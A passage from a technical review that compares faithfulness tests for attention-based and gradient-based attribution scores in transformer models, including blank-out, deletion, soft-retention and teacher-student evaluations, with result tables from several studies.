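Cue alignment and probing test whether a score matches what a linguist would expect. To test faithfulness, Mohebbi and colleagues computed blank-out scores, using the probability of the correct form relative to the incorrect one. They combined the attention-based scores across layers with rollout and took the gradients at the input embeddings. The average rank correlations with the blank-out scores were:

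| Score | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, actual residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norms, residual, first normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient-based scores | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.21 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

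The paper didn't test effective attention, but BLiMP sentences are far shorter than 64 tokens, so it should score the same as raw attention.

Even the best correlations look low, though they may be about as high as this test allows. In a sentence with one decisive word, the blank-out scores of the remaining tokens are probably small and their order close to arbitrary. Suppose a score always ranks the cue first, as the blank-out test does, and orders the other tokens at random. For a text of n tokens, its expected rank correlation is

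3 / (n + 1)

which is 0.27 for ten tokens. A perfect cue detector could therefore do no better than Value Zeroing did. This also means that a single misplaced token can change the results a lot, as it could in the comparison with gradients.

In "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99. Value Zeroing ranked "pictures" highest among the words. The gradient methods tended to highlight "hat", the singular noun nearer the verb, and the attention-based scores tended to favour [CLS].

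Value Zeroing and its reference both remove part of a token and measure what changes. But the overlap is limited, because blanking out a word, as the reference does, also changes the attention weights, and Value Zeroing never uses the predicted probability.

### Removing many tokens together

Modarressi and colleagues object to blank-out scores because they miss redundancy. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either "great" or "amusing" may leave the sentiment unchanged, so both words get low scores. To test DecompX, they instead replaced a growing share of the highest-scoring tokens with [MASK] and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. For fine-tuned BERT-base, the results were as follows (higher is better):

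| Score | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward block | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient×input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

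DecompX did best on every dataset. It also did best when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens first. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy fell by 2.6 points, from 92.9%, when it was given only the tenth of the tokens that DecompX scored highest. The drop was 7.3 points with the best of the other attention-based methods and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

The last row of the table suggests that DecompX's lead comes from including the classifier. Without it, DecompX's scores have no sign and aren't specific to a class, and its results are close to those of integrated gradients on three datasets and worse on SST-2. The researchers also reduced both gradient methods to vector lengths, which discards their signs. Only full DecompX could therefore distinguish words that support the predicted class from words that oppose it, and removing an opposing word raises the probability that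 the test is meant to lower. A comparison with signed gradient×input, or with the repaired gradients of Ali and colleagues, would have been more informative.

In another test, the researchers trained a new BERT on only the top-ranked tokens, keeping 20% of the tokens in single sentences and 40% in sentence pairs. This avoids testing a model on partly masked inputs unlike its training data. On SST-2, accuracy was 92.2% with tokens chosen by DecompX, 88.3% with ALTI, 72.4% with GlobEnc and 67.2% with gradient×input. These results show which tokens are useful for predicting the label, but the original BERT may have relied on others.

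Modarressi and colleagues also ran Value Zeroing on RoBERTa fine-tuned for SST-2 and MNLI, where it did poorly at identifying tokens to remove. They acknowledge that differences in set-up may have contributed. The two papers needn't contradict each other, because a BLiMP sentence has one cue, so removing single tokens works well there, whereas a review often has several words that are each enough to support the prediction. Value Zeroing also doesn't take the class into account, which matters more when a text contains evidence on both sides.

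### Why GlobEnc can match gradients and still fail

GlobEnc's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with gradient×input on SST-2, but their correlation with blank-out scores on BLiMP was about zero. These results are compatible because gradient×input doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing a token either.

If a score has a correlation of 0.77 with a reference, and the reference has a correlation of 0.1 with the blank-out scores, the score's own correlation with the blank-out scores can be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.71. The gradient-based scores on BLiMP had correlations of roughly 0.1 with the blank-out scores before fine-tuning, so GlobEnc's −0.01 is well inside this range. This assumes that GlobEnc agrees with gradient×input as well on BLiMP as it does on SST-2, which nobody seems to have checked.

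The studies also differ in which position they explain. GlobEnc reads the scores from [CLS] in a fine-tuned classifier, while the BLiMP test reads them from [MASK] in a model that predicts words. Counting the residual raised agreement with gradients in GlobEnc but lowered agreement with blank-out scores in the BLiMP test. One possible cause is that the residual raises the score of [MASK] itself. If the ranking includes [MASK], moving it from last place to first in a ten-token sentence can change the correlation by as much as 0.55.

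DecompX's deletion tests give a better comparison because they evaluate GlobEnc and gradient×input on the same texts and models. On SST-2, where the two had agreed closely, they scored nearly the same, at 0.307 and 0.310. ALTI did much better than both. High agreement with gradient×input was therefore a poor guide to which attention-based score would do best at removal.

### Whether the top token supports the prediction

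Deletion tests do not distinguish between two errors, choosing an unimportant token and choosing one that counts against the class. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) examine the second error in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They remove the token with the largest absolute score and record the change in the model's confidence in its prediction. They count a violation if the score was positive but the confidence rises, or if the score was negative but the confidence falls.

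They averaged over three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, setting its attention weights to zero, and replacing it with a mask. The transformers were VisualBERT and LXMERT, two encoders that answer questions about images. The other models used attention on top of recurrent or convolutional networks. The last column gives the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the removal effects:

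| Score | Violations, other models | Violations, transformers | Rank correlation, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 | 0.000 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 | 0.360 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.244 | 0.423 | 0.136 |
| Attention×gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 | 0.131 |
| Gradient×input | 0.121 | 0.501 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 | 0.318 |
| Rollout | not tested | 0.434 | 0.105 |
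| GAE | not tested | 0.212 | 0.434 |

Norm weighting reduced violations only slightly, as we would expect from a correction that ignores direction. More surprisingly, it lowered the rank correlation in transformers from 0.360 to 0.136, whereas on BLiMP it had improved the match with the effect of removing a token. Liu and colleagues took both scores from the last attention layer of models that combine words with image regions, so the contrast may be due more to the models than to norm weighting in general.

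In the transformers, gradient×input gave the wrong sign half the time. This fits the single-head derivation, in which the key path reversed the signs of two tokens out of three. It also fits the finding by Ali and colleagues that layer normalisation makes signed scores cancel. The test doesn't show how much either effect contributed.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of raw and norm-weighted attention to their lack of a sign. But in their table, GAE had the fewest violations in transformers, and its scores are never negative either. A score can pass without signs if it keeps opposing tokens away from the top. An ablation on one visual question-answering dataset supports this reading. Raw attention had a violation rate of 0.40. Multiplying the weights by the absolute gradient, which adds no sign but changes which token comes first, lowered the rate to 0.25, and using the signed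 gradient instead lowered it to 0.06.

A violation rate near 0.5 is also ambiguous. If the top-ranked token has almost no effect, confidence may rise or fall slightly, and about half the cases will count as violations. The 0.454 for raw attention could mean that the top tokens often oppose the prediction, or that they often have almost no effect, as with [SEP]. Reporting the size of the change alongside its sign would distinguish these cases.

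### How the removal method changes the result

A 2026 study of breast scans shows how much depends on the way a test removes part of the input. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* uses a vision transformer that sorts MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. It removes the highest-scoring image patches first and measures the area under the confidence curve, so lower is better. The fill-in is either a black patch or an attention mask, which takes the patch out of the softmax:

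| Score | Black patches | Attention mask | Attention mask, averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Last-layer attention | not reported | not applicable | 0.407 |
| Rollout | not reported | not applicable | 0.413 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.475 |

Grad-CAM weights a layer's features by their gradients. With black patches, no method clearly beat a random order, probably because a few black squares anywhere were enough to disrupt the model. With attention masks, the best methods did far better than a random order. A researcher who tried only black patches might have concluded that all the saliency maps were useless.

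The paper treats attention masking as the most principled choice because it adds no unnatural pixels. But masking redistributes the removed patch's attention to the remaining patches. In the single-head derivation, that was enough to reverse the sign of a token's effect. A score that holds attention fixed can therefore predict the effect of masking less accurately than one that doesn't, even if it describes the original computation at least as well.

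The last column tests whether gradient methods do better because they use information about the class. When their maps were averaged over the three classes, they were no better than attention, and Grad-CAM became worse. This matches what happened to DecompX without its classifier. Averaging may not be the only cause, because the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, which removed their signs. The model was also right on only 57% of the 116 test scans. Still, both studies suggest that much of the gap between attention-based and class-specific scores comes from information about the class, which correcting the attention weights alone cannot supply.

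### How much text the test leaves in

DecompX's test removes the same number of tokens for every method. Newer "soft" tests instead keep each token with a probability equal to its score and set its embedding to zero otherwise, which is meant to avoid the abrupt edits of ordinary deletion. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with higher average scores therefore keeps more of the text.

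Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.16. Both methods rank the tokens the same way. But if each score is used as the probability of keeping its token, the first method keeps 1.8 tokens on average and the second only 1.2, so the first will usually do better on a test of whether the kept tokens are sufficient for the prediction.

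The effect is large in practice. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 tokens and had a sufficiency of 0.132. Last-layer attention kept 17 and had a sufficiency of 0.052, and Value Zeroing kept 8 and had 0.032. By this measure, random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 tokens.

Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text, and to repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. In the example, the power ½ turns the second method's scores into the first's, so the two get the same result. With this control, attention, Value Zeroing and four gradient-based methods were nearly tied on sufficiency. Averaged over five datasets, their scores were within 0.012 of each other on one model and 0.009 on the other, and all were clearly above random.

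Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion, measuring how often the predicted label changed. Averaged over three classification tasks, the results were:

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.276 | 0.302 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Gradient×input | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 |

Here attention beat the gradient methods on average, the reverse of what Ali and colleagues found for sentiment classifiers built on BERT's embeddings. Attention was ahead on the two sentiment datasets, but gradient×input was ahead on yes/no questions about a passage, with 0.296 against attention's 0.239 on Llama.

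Llama and Mistral are decoders and predict the label from the last position of a prompt that also contains instructions, so how methods rank on them is weak evidence of how they rank on BERT. The objection to soft tests still applies to BERT, because it concerns the arithmetic of the test and not the model.

### Giving the scores to another model

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, avoid removal altogether. They compute a map of scores between source and target words in a trained translation model, the teacher, and feed the map into the attention of an untrained student. The better the student then translates, the better they judge the scoring method to be. Both models have an encoder and a decoder. From German to English, with the map multiplied into the student's attention scores, the translations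 had the following BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Map | In the encoder's attention | In the decoder's attention to the source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 24.7 |
| Gradient×activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 28.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.5 |
| Gradient×input | 33.7 | 26.1 |

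In the encoder, attention and Value Zeroing did much better than the gradient methods, and the ranking was similar for French and Arabic. The ranking also held when the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation instead of a human one, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

However, these results are weak evidence that attention is more faithful. The researchers computed each map with the target translation already known, and the student receives the map at test time too. The map therefore partly describes the answer, and it scores well if the student can recover the answer from it. A word alignment taken from a dictionary might score very well, although it would contain no information about how the teacher worked.

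The design also seems to favour maps that look like attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer to reproduce each method's maps and measured how often it found the same top three source words. Across the methods, this overlap correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97. They conclude that the student benefits from what it can imitate, and a transformer can most easily imitate maps that another transformer's attention produced. The attention maps were also averaged over all layers, while most gradient maps came from the first layer. The gradient method that used the last encoder layer did better than the rest.

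One comparison in the study is less open to this objection because both maps come from the attention mechanism. With a larger teacher, mBART, most of the raw attention went to the last source token. Adding the attention map to the student's scores lowered BLEU slightly, from a baseline of 26.1 to 25.0, while adding the Value Zeroing map raised it to 43.4. We would expect this if the last token, like [SEP] in BERT, receives heavy attention but contributes little through its value vector.
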